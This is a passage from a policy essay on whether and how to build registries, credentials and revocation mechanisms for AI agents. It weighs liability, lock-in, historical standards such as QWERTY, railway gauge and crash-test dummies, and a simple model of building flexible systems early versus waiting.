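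That example supports the case for better records, but it also shows that collecting information requires rules. Somebody has to define an incident, decide which companies must report one and say who may read the reports. A legislature will learn much more about fraud than about exclusion from a log that records what agents cost shops but not which customers the shops turned away. Poor information can also be worse than none. Chan and colleagues cite Benjamin Edelman's 2009 study of TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy certificates to websites, which found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than the uncertified ones.

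The need for information is therefore a good reason to build some records early. It is a much weaker reason to bar unregistered agents from trading, since a government could learn a lot from a sample of agents, voluntary registration or random audits.

### Someone has to answer

The argument from accountability supports something closer to a universal register. A person harmed by an unidentifiable agent has nobody to sue, whatever the law provides, and the agent is a poor target for punishment. Fines and prison sentences deter people because people care about money and freedom. Kolt doubts that the same threats would work on an AI agent unless somebody built it to respond to them. Sanctions therefore have to reach a person or organisation.

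Finding that person is harder than reading a name off a credential, because one company trains the model, another turns it into an agent, a third offers it to customers, and a user gives it a task. Lawyers call this the problem of many hands. Kolt thinks that applying agency law crudely to AI would make things worse by rewarding companies for not controlling their products. Under that law, the less control an employer or other principal has over an agent, the less likely the principal is to be liable for the agent's wrongs.

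Kolt suggests asking instead who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. In Dana's case, the software company could have capped the number of orders and could probably afford the shipping, whereas Dana may not have known that her agent would keep trying. By this test, the company should bear most of the loss. The shop might bear some of it because its page stalled.

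This complicates the idea that a register leaves liability open. If the register names only Dana, the shop will pursue Dana, because hers is the name it has. A court could still hold the company liable, but somebody would first have to find out which company ran the agent and get its records. A register that is neutral between liability rules would have to list everyone who might be responsible, which would cost more and expose more people's data.

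Chan and colleagues support identification but warn that weaker anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers, so identity binding may not suit every use of agents. A worker whose agent sends documents to a newspaper has a much better reason to stay anonymous than a customer buying a laptop. The accountability argument is strongest for contracts and payments, which are also Hadfield's focus.

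### Having no register favours someone too

When a society has no enforcement system, agents still act, and some people benefit from its absence at the expense of others. Critics of early enforcement sometimes overlook this and write as though a society that builds nothing has kept its options open. Anonymity, for example, helps anyone who profits from posing as many people. Chan and colleagues mention a man who generated music by machine, streamed it through many fake accounts, and defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars, taking the money from a system that other musicians relied on.

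Well-known companies benefit for a different reason. A shop that can't check an unfamiliar agent's credentials may accept agents only from firms it has heard of, so a small company with a good product has no way to prove itself. Private ID schemes could help, but Chan and colleagues point out that a dominant company might refuse to recognise its competitors' IDs. Businesses already have this problem with reviews, since a restaurant can't take its Yelp profile to Google.

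Hadfield also argues that where governments have not set standards, AI companies and industry-led bodies have been deciding how much risk is acceptable, with little public input. She calls this a democratic deficit. To remedy it, she and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose that governments set the required outcomes and license competing private regulators to work out the technical details. A regulator that failed to deliver the outcomes could lose its licence.

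Waiting is therefore not neutral. But a public register wouldn't necessarily be better, since it would also favour some people, perhaps including the same well-known companies. The comparison also has to consider which mistake is easier to correct. A legislature that has built nothing can still build something next year, but it will have less freedom if private schemes have attracted most shops by then, because in Arthur's model an early lead becomes hard to overturn.

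A milder version of the position, which Bullock (2026) called "radical optionality" in a July newsletter, avoids some of these difficulties. It holds that governments should take steps that widen their later choices without creating significant barriers to progress. Bullock's examples include better security at AI laboratories and a supply of people able to evaluate models, neither of which would require anyone to ask permission before using an agent.

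### Which parts governments should provide

People who want the machinery built early disagree on who should build it. Alan Chan, in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, expects companies to provide most of it because it will make their products more useful. The only job he thinks clearly requires a government is giving agents' credential systems a way to check government-issued IDs.

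| Part of the infrastructure | Who is likely to build it | Government's role for now |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for controlling an agent, such as spending limits and undo functions | AI companies, because users want control | Test whether the tools serve users |
| Ways for agents to deal with websites and with each other | Companies, with help from bodies such as the IETF | Watch for weak security, favouritism and incompatible systems |
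| Checks on government-issued IDs | Private contractors can build the protocols | Provide access to the means of verifying an ID |
| Protection against failures that spread between companies, such as shared monitoring and emergency pauses | Companies, but only in part | Gather information, with a stronger case for stepping in |

The last row differs because few customers choose an agent based on how much it endangers the whole economy. Chan notes that the United States created its council for monitoring financial stability only after the 2008 crisis, and standardised emergency pauses in share trading only after the 1987 crash. He also gives reasons to be wary of government-built systems, since officials may lack the skill to build them and people may avoid them for fear of surveillance.

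Hadfield leaves less to private schemes, since a scheme can only govern its own members. If an agent copies a photographer's pictures for its shop listings, the agent's membership in Visa's programme doesn't help the photographer, because she never joined it. To pursue her claim, she needs a public record that outsiders can consult. Hadfield's approach seems right for harms to strangers, while Chan's division of labour seems adequate for ordinary purchases, where both sides have already agreed to a payment network's terms.

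When Chan wrote, he saw no evidence that companies were favouring certain agents or making their systems incompatible, and he recommended monitoring for this now and intervening later. But the clearest evidence would be a market that one company had already closed to its rivals. His advice works only if governments can still change things by then, and whether they can is the point in dispute.

Estonia is taking a more direct role. On 12 November its cabinet approved a bill that would let people register a code for an agent acting on their behalf (Teige, *Estonia's Code for AI*, 2026). The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* gave reasons close to Hadfield's: it must be clear who is acting for whom, with what rights, and who is ultimately responsible. The government originally planned to let both companies and individuals register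 agents, and to allow several per person. It reduced this to one agent per individual, with an assessment before any expansion, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026).

The same report said that Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent eleven pages of comments calling the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous. Arne Ansper, one of its managers, explained that registering an agent does nothing to secure it. The agent would also need authentication and a way to sign that were as strong as an Estonian's ID card, or people might give broad powers to something much easier to steal. It was also unclear what the state would be registering. The government had announced digital identities for agents, but by October the economy minister said that the codes would give agents no identity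 of their own. Evidently, machinery can be built too early for technical reasons, even when nobody objects to the values behind it.

### When registration becomes an off-switch

Registering an agent is optional under Estonia's draft scheme but would be mandatory under Hadfield's. Her method of enforcement is the most serious problem for her distinction between process and substance.

Hadfield wants to make buyers responsible for checking that an agent is registered. Employers already face penalties for failing to check that a new worker may legally take the job, and banks have to confirm that a company seeking a loan is properly registered. Businesses that deal with AI agents would have a similar duty. This would spread the work of enforcement among thousands of businesses and give agent companies a strong reason to register. If an agent broke the law, the authorities could revoke its registration,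 and every law-abiding business would have to stop dealing with it. She calls this an off-switch and counts it as an advantage. For the register of models, she suggests that software might check a model's registration every time someone uses it.

Even before the legislature passes any rule about agents' conduct, the law creating the agent register bars unregistered agents from trading with legitimate businesses. It lets whoever runs the register exclude an agent from the market, and it requires shops to turn away customers they would have been happy to serve. A retired programmer who builds a shopping agent for a neighbour has to register it or stop. People might support these choices about who may trade and who can exclude them, but the choices are substantive in any ordinary sense.

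Hadfield's own history of registration supports the same conclusion. Medieval rulers granted guilds the exclusive right to practise a trade, and the guilds kept records of who could take part. She writes that this controlled entry and distributed wealth among the members and the ruler. Her plan for frontier models is similar in that the government could suspend a registration once it detected "significant enough risks". Somebody would have to judge how much risk is enough, but registration was supposed to let governments postpone that dispute.

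*How to Count AIs* (2026) similarly suggests that agents should have to act through a registered, company-like body called an A-corp to take economically significant actions. The credential would normally hide the user's name from the shop, which protects privacy better than Hadfield's public link might. But a business that failed to check the credential could share liability, and unregistered agents could lose access to legitimate financial services. The paper acknowledges that this would leave unaffiliated AIs little room for significant legitimate activity. According to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, US Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents and wants agents to behave like fiduciaries, people with a legal duty to put a client's interests first. His plan would introduce the registry and a demanding rule of conduct together.

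An optional register would avoid most of this objection, but the fraudsters people most want to identify would not sign up. Private companies might then make registration compulsory in practice. Chan's *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure* describes how a website could use its anti-bot software to block every agent without a valid ID. Websites and agent companies already disagree over who gets to decide which agents to block.

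The best reply is that creating a power to exclude is different from deciding how to use it. A legislature can write the grounds for revocation later, amend them after an election and let courts overturn bad decisions. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield and her co-authors argue that a legal order is good at handling such changes. When a legislature requires seat belts, or forbids businesses to turn customers away because of their race, people adjust and the rest of the law continues to work. Company registration gives this reply some support. In Britain, the registrar can strike off a company that seems to have stopped trading, and a court can later restore it.

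This is a strong answer to the claim that the off-switch fixes values for good, but a weaker defence of starting before anyone has agreed on the grounds for revocation. Until a legislature writes those grounds, the people who run the register will have to use their own, and companies will adapt to them. A revocation could also take effect within seconds. If an appeal takes six months, a small agent company with enough cash for two could close before it wins its case. And a court that can review a public registrar's decisions may have no similar power over a payment network that drops an agent under its own terms.

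The Knight essay itself raises another difficulty. It holds that law depends on ordinary people's willingness to enforce it, and that their refusal to go along with unlawful orders is an important protection against bad governments. Its example is private employers resisting a demand to fire people who oppose the government's decrees. An automatic check, with penalties for anyone who skips it, would leave a shop much less room to refuse. If an official revoked the agents of a political opponent's campaign, thousands of checkout systems would comply before any owner had heard about it.

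A legislature could avoid some of these problems by setting out the grounds for revocation and a fast route of appeal in the same law that creates the register. This would be far less than a full code of conduct for agents, so most of Hadfield's case for starting early would still hold. But the legislature could no longer leave the whole argument about values until after the machinery was built.

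Supporters of early building recognise the danger of lock-in. Chan and colleagues list it among the main challenges for agent infrastructure, for much the same reason as Arthur. Their example is the internet's insecure routing system, which has been slow to give way to a safer version. They say it will be important to adopt procedures for updating agent infrastructure, and suggest that specialised institutions could maintain it as the IETF maintains the internet's. They do not specify who could start an update, or what would happen to businesses that ignored it. The IETF also maintains the standard for that routing system, so such an institution was evidently not enough to bring quick change, even to fix a security flaw that hardly anyone would defend.

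## The case that lock-in is overstated

Change can be slow for reasons other than lock-in. People may keep an old system because it works well enough, or because replacing it would cost more than it would save. Sceptics think reasons like these explain most of the famous cases. They think a standard that does serious harm rarely lasts long, because somebody can make money or win votes by getting rid of it. They also think laws and business decisions affect how people use a system far more than its technical design does.

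### Three degrees of path dependence

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have made the part of this case about markets in the most detail. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, their 1995 paper, separates three claims that people often confuse. Agent IDs can illustrate each of them.

- First-degree path dependence: an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Shops settle on one of two equally good ID formats, and changing to the other would cost money for no gain.
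- Second-degree path dependence: the choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. Shops adopt a format that proves easy to abuse in a kind of fraud that no one had yet invented.
- Third-degree path dependence: people know, or could find out, that a better option exists and is worth the cost of getting it, and they still don't get it. Every shop would gain from a joint move to a better format, but each waits for the others.

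Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two degrees of path dependence are everywhere, since anything durable ties the present to the past. They think only the third justifies alarm, because only in that case could someone have done better with the knowledge available at the time. A regulator facing a second-degree error would have had no more foresight than the shops. They complain that other economists treat evidence for the two weaker claims as support for the strongest.

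They expect third-degree cases to be rare because a known improvement is a chance to make money. In one of Arthur's own examples, technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and technology B only 4, but B gains value faster and is worth more in total if a hundred people adopt it. People who choose one at a time, without looking ahead, will all pick A. However, a company that owned B could pay the early adopters to choose it and recover the money from later ones. Buyers who expected a large market might choose B even without being paid.

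Video recorders show that a later standard can displace an early leader. Sony began selling its Betamax machine in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years. RCA brought out a machine using the rival VHS format in the summer of 1977, and VHS was outselling Betamax within months. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS. Its larger cassette recorded for longer, and four reviews in *Consumer Reports* found no consistent difference in picture quality, though people often say VHS was the inferior format and got lucky. Sony's lead was easier to overcome than it sounds, however, because most households had not yet bought a recorder.

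Third-degree errors are rare partly because of how Liebowitz and Margolis define them. They include the cost of organising a change, which is reasonable economics. But if bringing ten thousand shops together would cost more than a better format would save, they would say that the shops have made no remediable mistake, even though the shops are still stuck with the worse format.

Their measure of harm also ignores who gains and who loses, because it adds up gains and losses across everyone. Suppose an ID format saves shops $10 million a year and costs people without passports $4 million in lost business. By this measure the format is efficient, even if the shops never compensate those people. The third degree is therefore a good test for waste but a poor one for this kind of injustice, which is usually what worries critics of enforcement systems.

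In a 1998 encyclopedia entry on path dependence, Liebowitz and Margolis also acknowledged that their argument depends on voluntary exchange. Slaves could not buy their way out of slavery, and the subjects of a despot cannot write an enforceable contract to pay the despot to leave. Where such coercion is possible, they accepted that bad arrangements might last a long time. They were also less confident about law that develops out of earlier law. Their argument therefore fits a shop choosing between two payment networks' credentials better than a small firm whose agents a public registrar has struck off.

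### What politics can do that design cannot

People may still be able to vote or campaign their way out of lock-in where they cannot buy an alternative. Mueller and Badiei (2019) argue in *Requiem for a Dream* that human rights are mainly a political and institutional achievement, and that attempts to secure them through the internet's standards oversimplify how technology and society affect each other.

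Encryption shows why this is plausible. An encrypted connection stops an eavesdropper from reading a message on its way to a company, but it doesn't stop a court from ordering the company to hand the message over if the law allows it. Similarly, a credential that hides Dana's name from a shop protects her little if a statute requires the shop to record every customer's passport number. But one that reveals her name may do her little harm if the law forbids the shop to keep the name and someone enforces that law.

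This argument usefully corrects the view that a well-designed agent ID would settle the privacy question, but it does less to show that a badly designed one is harmless. A law that guarantees wheelchair users entry to a library, for example, does not get them inside until somebody builds a ramp. *Tech and Human Rights Study* (2025) argues for attending to design because technical standards can influence how well products protect privacy or serve disabled people. The two positions are compatible, since a standard can make a right easier or harder to protect without determining whether anyone protects it.

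The sceptics predict that if markets and politics are in charge, people should be able to replace a harmful standard once they recognise the harm. Three old standards had quite different outcomes.

### The keyboard dispute

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, gave economists their favourite example of lock-in. Christopher Latham Sholes rearranged the letters on his early typewriter to stop its typebars from jamming. Remington bought the manufacturing rights in 1873, but at the start of the 1880s the United States had little more than 5,000 machines with the QWERTY layout. When touch typing arrived, typists learned it on Remington's keyboard. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave more typists a reason to learn it. Rival manufacturers adopted QWERTY because they could change their keys cheaply, while typists could not easily retrain.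 David concluded that the industry had standardised too early "on the wrong system".

That conclusion depends on a better system having existed. David's candidate was the keyboard layout that August Dvorak, an education professor, patented in the 1930s. David reported that in US Navy experiments in the 1940s, typists retrained on it repaid the cost of their training within ten days of full-time work.

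In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. In *Typing Errors* (1996), published in Reason, they described their search for the Navy report, which several major libraries could not produce. They eventually found a copy held by a pro-Dvorak organisation. The table sets out the trials they discuss in most detail.

| Trial | Typists | Result | Main weakness |
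|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1944 | 14 learned Dvorak and 18 had more training on QWERTY | Speed rose 75 per cent on Dvorak and 28 per cent on QWERTY | The two groups' speeds came from different calculations, and Dvorak himself reportedly ran the trial |
| Earle Strong, for the US government, 1956 | 10 learned Dvorak, and a matched group of 10 later had more training on QWERTY | Dvorak typists needed over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed, then improved more slowly than the QWERTY group | Small groups, and a dispute about Strong's impartiality |
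| Western Electric, 1973 | 6 learned Dvorak | 2.6 per cent faster than before after 104 hours | No QWERTY group for comparison |
| Oregon State University, 1978 | QWERTY typists learned Dvorak | 97.6 per cent of their old speed after 100 hours | No QWERTY group for comparison |

The Navy trial is the worst of these. The report compared each Dvorak typist's first test with the last, but for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which raised the starting speed and lowered the final one. The change at the start alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. The report also doesn't explain how the typists were chosen. Dvorak, then the Navy's leading expert on time and motion, owned the patent on the Dvorak keyboard.

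Strong's trial was better controlled, but it has critics too. According to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, Dvorak's supporters accuse Liebowitz and Margolis of leaving out facts about Strong, usually that he had opposed the new layout for years before he tested it. Even if he was fair, two groups of ten could not reliably detect a difference of 3 or 4 per cent.

A difference of that size is still possible, since studies of hand and finger movements estimate the gap between the layouts at a few percentage points. If Dvorak is 5 per cent faster and takes a typist 100 hours to learn, she would have to type for another 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, to make up the lost time. Many typists would sensibly refuse to switch. A child who has never typed doesn't face the same extra learning time, because she has to learn one layout or the other, and a computer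 can switch between them in seconds. Few people choose Dvorak even now, which suggests that its advantage is small, or that they care more about being able to use other people's keyboards.

David argued that employers hadn't paid for retraining because a typist could take the new skill to a competitor. This explains why employers would pass up a small advantage much better than it explains why they would pass up a large one. An employer who could recover the whole cost in ten days would not have needed the typist to stay long.

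The newest research also weakens the idea that QWERTY won by accident. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argue that Sholes put letters next to each other inside the machine only if they rarely occur together in English. In the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, they found that letters with neighbouring typebars came together 146 times with the 1873 layout, compared with 2,358 times with Dvorak's. QWERTY was therefore very well suited to the machine it came on. Their claim that it remains efficient for modern typists is weaker because it relies largely on ten common letter pairs and five common groups of three.

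QWERTY has outlived the typewriters that made it necessary. Its survival shows that a standard can last for 150 years, but is poor evidence that people will put up with a seriously harmful one.

### Thirteen thousand miles in two days

The railways of the southern United States changed their gauge, the distance between the rails, almost all at once. Gauge looks even harder to change than a keyboard layout, because track is heavy and expensive, every locomotive and wagon has to fit it, and a railway that changes alone loses the benefit of matching its neighbours.

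By the 1880s, at least 95 per cent of American railway track outside the South was standard gauge (4 feet 8½ inches), according to *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019). About three quarters of the South's track was 5 feet wide. Where the gauges met, workers had to unload freight or lift each car and change its wheels. Beginning early on 31 May 1886, crews narrowed 13,000 miles of southern track to 4 feet 9 inches in about 36 hours, which was close enough to standard gauge for standard trains to run on.

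The speed came from months of preparation. Managers agreed on the dates in advance, and some lines changed early so that supervisors from elsewhere could watch and learn. *The Change Of Gauge Of Southern Railroads In 1886*, in Scientific American Supplement, describes gangs of 24 to 26 men, each with its own section of track. Every man earned $1.50 for the job, however long it took. A few lines offered prizes to the fastest gangs, who tended to hammer in too few spikes. Freight traffic across the South stopped for about three days.

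The South had an organization that could move all the adopters together, which Arthur's model lacks. Most of the railways belonged to the Southern Railway and Steamship Association, a cartel that fixed freight prices and had its own staff, auditors and penalties. Gross argues that the cartel gave its members a place to coordinate and a way to recover their money. The railways paid for the conversion, and traffic moved to them from steamships, most strongly on shorter routes. They didn't pass their savings on to shippers through lower prices, at least up to 1890, the year Congress outlawed such cartels.

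This is strong evidence that people can reverse a physical standard with large increasing returns, but weaker evidence that they end up with the best one. Gross notes that engineers tend to prefer a gauge wider than the standard for its speed, stability and capacity, so the South may have given up a slightly better gauge to join the majority. The speed of the change is also less reassuring for agent IDs than it seems, because a payment network that moved its shops to a new format would do so for the reasons the cartel had, and it might keep the savings.

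### The average man in the driver's seat

Car safety is a much harder case for the sceptics. In 1973 American regulators adopted a standard crash-test dummy with the height and weight of an average man. In 1986 they approved its better-known successor, the Hybrid III, which represents a man about 5 feet 9 inches tall and about 172 pounds. Carmakers have spent decades designing seat belts and airbags to protect that dummy.

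In 2000, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes US car safety rules, added a small female dummy to its frontal crash tests, with a phase-in from 2003. The dummy represents a woman about 4 feet 11 inches tall and about 108 pounds, smaller than about 95 per cent of American women. Engineers designed it largely by scaling down the male dummy. American rules have never required a dummy the size of an average woman.

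Women do get hurt more often in comparable crashes. Bose, Segui-Gomez and Crandall (2011), in *Vulnerability of Female Drivers Involved in Motor Vehicle Crashes*, examined American crashes from 1998 to 2008 and found that the odds of severe injury were 47 per cent higher for belted women drivers than for belted men. Forman and colleagues (2019), in *Automobile Injury Trends in the Contemporary Fleet*, put the difference at 73 per cent for frontal crashes, after controlling for crash severity, age and build.

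Neither figure measures the effect of the dummy. Women tend to drive smaller cars, for example, and researchers can only partly correct for this. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared men and women in more closely matched crashes in 2021, most of the gap in serious injuries disappeared, though women were still about twice as likely to suffer a moderate injury such as a broken bone. The gap in deaths has also narrowed. NHTSA estimated in 2022 that women in front seats were about 18 per cent more likely than men to die in similar impacts in cars up to model year 2009, and about 6 per cent more likely in 2010 to 2020 models. Better belts and airbags probably explain much of this improvement, and the small female dummy may have helped.

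Revision has still been extremely slow. In November 2025, 52 years after regulators adopted the male standard, the US Department of Transportation published the design of THOR-05F, a small female dummy whose neck, pelvis and legs follow women's anatomy. At the start of 2026 the department still had to adopt it by regulation and decide which tests would require it. The legal minimum tests put the older small female dummy in the driver's seat, but the main frontal test for the government's five-star ratings puts the male dummy there and the small female dummy in the front passenger seat.

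It's hard to say whether this is a third-degree error, because nobody has a good estimate of how many injuries a better dummy would prevent. It isn't permanent either. But the sceptics predict that people will fix a standard once they know it is doing harm, and regulators have had strong evidence of a difference in injuries for many years without requiring an average-sized female dummy.

### Whose losses get a standard changed

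The railways fixed their gauge problem because the companies that suffered from it also had the power to fix it. They lost money wherever the gauge changed, could see the loss in their accounts, and belonged to the organisation that arranged the conversion. A carmaker, by contrast, loses very little when a woman breaks her leg in a car that passed every test. Anyone may comment on a proposed safety rule, but carmakers employ engineers to do so, and most of the people who will be injured in a car don't yet know that they will be.

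Women are about half of American drivers, which shows that even a large group can wait decades for change. This is partly because their extra risk appears only in statistics about thousands of crashes, so no woman can tell from her own injury whether a different crash-test dummy would have prevented it.

Airbags show how much it matters whether harm can be traced to its cause. In the 1990s they killed dozens of children and some short women who sat close to the steering wheel, often in slow crashes that were otherwise survivable. The victims had no special influence over regulators, but federal investigators could examine each death and identify the airbag as the cause, which nobody could reasonably dispute. NHTSA let carmakers reduce the force of airbags in 1997, and three years later it issued a rule requiring crash tests with a small female dummy.

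If this pattern holds for AI agents, the same ID format could be easy to correct if it lets fraud through and very hard to correct if it keeps out honest people. Payment networks and shops would notice the fraud and want the format replaced, because they would pay for the losses. Keeping out honest people would cost them a few sales they never knew about. Whether agent IDs lock in a norm may therefore depend on who would lose money if the norm were bad.

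### Which histories people remember

This comparison relies on a few cases, all well known because somebody found them remarkable. David admitted that his keyboard story could not establish how much of the world works the same way. Liebowitz and Margolis complained in their encyclopedia entry that writers on path dependence return to the same handful of examples.

Selective histories can make lock-in look much more common than it is. Suppose people quietly revise 900 of 1,000 standards and get stuck with the other 100. Historians write about ten of the stuck ones, because they make good stories, and two of the revised ones. Someone who read all twelve histories would think that standards get stuck 83 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 10 per cent.

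Some supposed cases of lock-in may not be lock-in. David cited Britain's small railway wagons as another example of an industry locked in by its past choices. In 1997, the economic historian Van Vleck examined British coal wagons more closely and concluded that their small size was an efficient response to local conditions.

Sceptics choose their examples too. Writers celebrate the gauge change because moving 13,000 miles of track in two days was so unusual, which makes it weak evidence of how often such efforts succeed. Lock-in can also stay hidden, because a standard looks successful when nobody counts the people it harms. If American crash records had never included the sex of the people injured, the male crash-test dummy would now look like a successful standard that nobody had needed to revise.

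A fairer method is to choose a whole class of rules in advance and follow all of them. Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein did something like this in the 1990s with the laws that American states passed to allow limited liability companies. The laws tended strongly toward uniformity, as increasing returns would predict, but the earliest version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard. This is better evidence against the power of an early lead than individual cases like the keyboard layout. However, each state legislature could amend its own law without asking the others, whereas a shop that depends on a global payment network can't rewrite the network's credential format.

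## The case for building now and planning for revision

Some people want to build agent infrastructure now and make it as easy to amend as a state's company law. They agree with Hadfield that waiting does harm, and with her critics that the first version will contain value choices that people later regret. They would therefore make ease of change a requirement for launch, like security.

Lynne Kiesling and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee make the general case in Notice & Comment's *Epistemic Humility as a Principle of Adaptive Regulation*. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, they point out that some of the knowledge a regulator needs is scattered among many people, and a public consultation can collect part of it. Other knowledge it needs doesn't exist yet, because nobody has had to react to the rule. Respondents to NIST's draft paper could describe how companies handle passwords and tokens today,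 but not how shops and thieves will behave once most agents carry IDs. Kiesling and Lee conclude that an agency should act anyway and write rules it can correct.

### Collingridge's dilemma and his answer

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes Collingridge's summary of the early stage of his dilemma: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". He used the car as an example. In 1908, changing how people designed and used cars would have been easy, but nobody could have predicted the effects of leaded petrol and millions of exhaust pipes. By the time those effects were obvious, too much else depended on the car for change to be easy.

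He did not think this made control hopeless. He expected attempts at better prediction to fail, so he recommended making decisions that people can correct. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes his test, under which a decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake imposes only small costs that they can remove quickly and cheaply. A company that can update every shop's software overnight still fails the test if it can't find out which honest customers the software turns away.

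Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, draw more practical advice from Collingridge's work. He preferred many small units to a few large ones. When nobody knew what a correction would cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because abandoning them wastes less money. For AI agents, this would mean using several issuers of short-lived credentials instead of one permanent registry, and putting checks in a shop's software instead of in a chip.

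Croy objected that flexibility costs money and that somebody has to decide how much to spend on it. In 1908 nobody could have predicted air pollution from cars or estimated what monitoring it would cost. If prediction is as hopeless as Collingridge thought, a designer can't tell whether future mistakes will be bad enough to justify the expense. Croy preferred a weaker rule of including some easily corrected options among those under development.

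His objection is weaker if people can predict some of what will go wrong. Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, argues that experience since the 1970s refutes the bleakest version of the dilemma. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways, as when a new kind of factory emits a known pollutant, and regulators have controlled many such risks well. They have had more trouble controlling harms that depend on how people and political groups respond to the technology. Agent IDs carry both kinds of risk. Engineers already know a lot about how thieves steal tokens, but much less about whether shops will use IDs to charge some customers more.

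### Designing for disagreement

Collingridge wrote about correcting mistakes, but people may disagree about what counts as one. In *Tussle in Cyberspace* (2002), Clark, Wroclawski and colleagues used "tussle" for the continuing contest between parties whose interests conflict, such as people who want to talk privately and governments that want to listen. They thought engineers should not try to pick the winner. A good design would let the result differ from place to place, so that people could pursue their interests within the system instead of breaking it or working around it.

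They also recommended keeping the functions people fight over separate from the rest. Internet domain names, for example, both identify computers and display trademarks, so a trademark dispute can interfere with how people reach a machine. An agent ID could cause similar trouble if the same number were used both to stop a faulty agent and to look up its user's credit history. People who objected to the credit checks would then have to oppose the safety system too.

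Kiesling and Lee give the example of public chargers for electric cars, which US states regulate differently. California divides the work of providing them between utilities and private operators. Florida let utilities build networks at their customers' expense, then reversed course in 2024 because of worries about competition. Texas generally bars utilities from owning public chargers. The same car can charge in all three states, so each could choose its own policy and learn from the others. In the same way, one country could require agents to name their users while its neighbour forbade shops to ask for names, if the credential format allowed both.

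Clark and colleagues did not claim that such a design would be neutral, since the options that designers include affect who wins. The design also does not make the sides equal. If a credential lets Dana withhold her name but every large shop insists on seeing it, the shops get their way. Dana is still better off in one respect, because a later law could protect her anonymity without anyone having to redesign the credential.

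### Separating mechanism from policy

To make rules easy to change, programmers use a more specific technique, separating mechanism (what a system can do) from policy (the rules about when it should do it). *HYDRA* (Wulf, Cohen and colleagues, 1974), an early statement of the principle, says that "protection is a mechanism; security is a policy". It describes the core of an operating system at Carnegie-Mellon University. A program could use a file only if it held a "capability", an unforgeable reference that lists what its holder may do with the file. The core checked capabilities but let others decide who should have them.

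An agent credential can work in much the same way. Dana's might carry the name of the issuer, a number for the running agent, a spending limit and an expiry date. The shop would keep its rules in a separate file, where one line might let agents spend up to $600 without a phone call to the user. If a new law lowered the limit to $300, the shop would change that line and nobody would need a new credential. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a similar design for legal duties, in which a component checks an agent's act against separate legal instruments before the agent performs it.

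However, a shop can apply only the policies that the credential's data fields support. Suppose the revocation field has two values, "valid" and "revoked". A legislature later decides that an agent under suspicion may keep buying food and medicine for its user, but nothing else, until an appeal is over. A shop that sees only "revoked" can't follow this law. It would need to know which purchases the revocation covers and whether an appeal is pending, and every issuer would have to start supplying those facts.

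Compulsory fields can be as restrictive as missing ones. Wulf and colleagues deliberately left ownership out of HYDRA's core because building it in would have ruled out some kinds of secure system. A credential that must name exactly one owner could not represent an agent shared by a family or a cooperative. Designers could add an optional field for every policy they can imagine, but a shop or a government could later demand the information in any of those fields.

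The principle also doesn't settle who should write the policy. In HYDRA, the designer of the higher-level software wrote it. With AI agents, the shop, the payment network and the legislature could all claim the job. Putting the rules in a separate file makes them easy to change for whoever controls the file, but Dana probably doesn't control it.

### When flexibility is worth its cost

An invented example shows when building now and planning to revise is better than waiting. Suppose a system prevents 10 units of harm in each of two periods, but with probability p its values prove wrong. Wrong values do damage only in period two, when a rigid system that has them causes 30 units of harm and prevents none.

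- Waiting prevents nothing in period one. By period two people have learned which values are right, so they build a correct system and gain 10 in total.
- Building a rigid system now gains 10 in period one. In period two it gains another 10 with probability 1 − p, or loses 30 with probability p. The expected total is 10 + 10(1 − p) − 30p = 20 − 40p, which beats waiting only if p is below 0.25.

Now suppose that p is 0.4, so that the rigid system yields only 4. A flexible system costs k more to build. If its values prove wrong, an attempt to revise it succeeds with probability q. Success costs 5 and restores the usual gain of 10, which leaves 5 for period two, while failure means the full loss of 30. The expected total is

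10 − k + 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × [5q − 30(1 − q)] = 4 − k + 14q.

If k is 2, the flexible system beats the rigid one when q, the chance of successful revision, is above about 0.14, but it beats waiting only when q is above about 0.57. At a one-in-three chance, a flexible system would therefore be better than a rigid one, but waiting would be better than building either. Supporters of planned revision can easily show that flexible systems beat rigid ones and overlook the comparison with waiting.

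The table shows how the thresholds change with p, keeping k at 2.

| Chance that the values prove wrong (p) | Rigid system yields | Flexible beats rigid if q is above | Flexible beats waiting if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 0.57 | No minimum |
| 0.2 | 12 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| 0.6 | −4 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | −12 | 0.07 | 0.86 |

The example leaves out some downsides of building early. If the wrong values did 10 units of harm in period one, the 0.57 would rise to 0.86. If instead failed attempts at revision did 5 units of harm, the 0.57 would rise to about 0.63.

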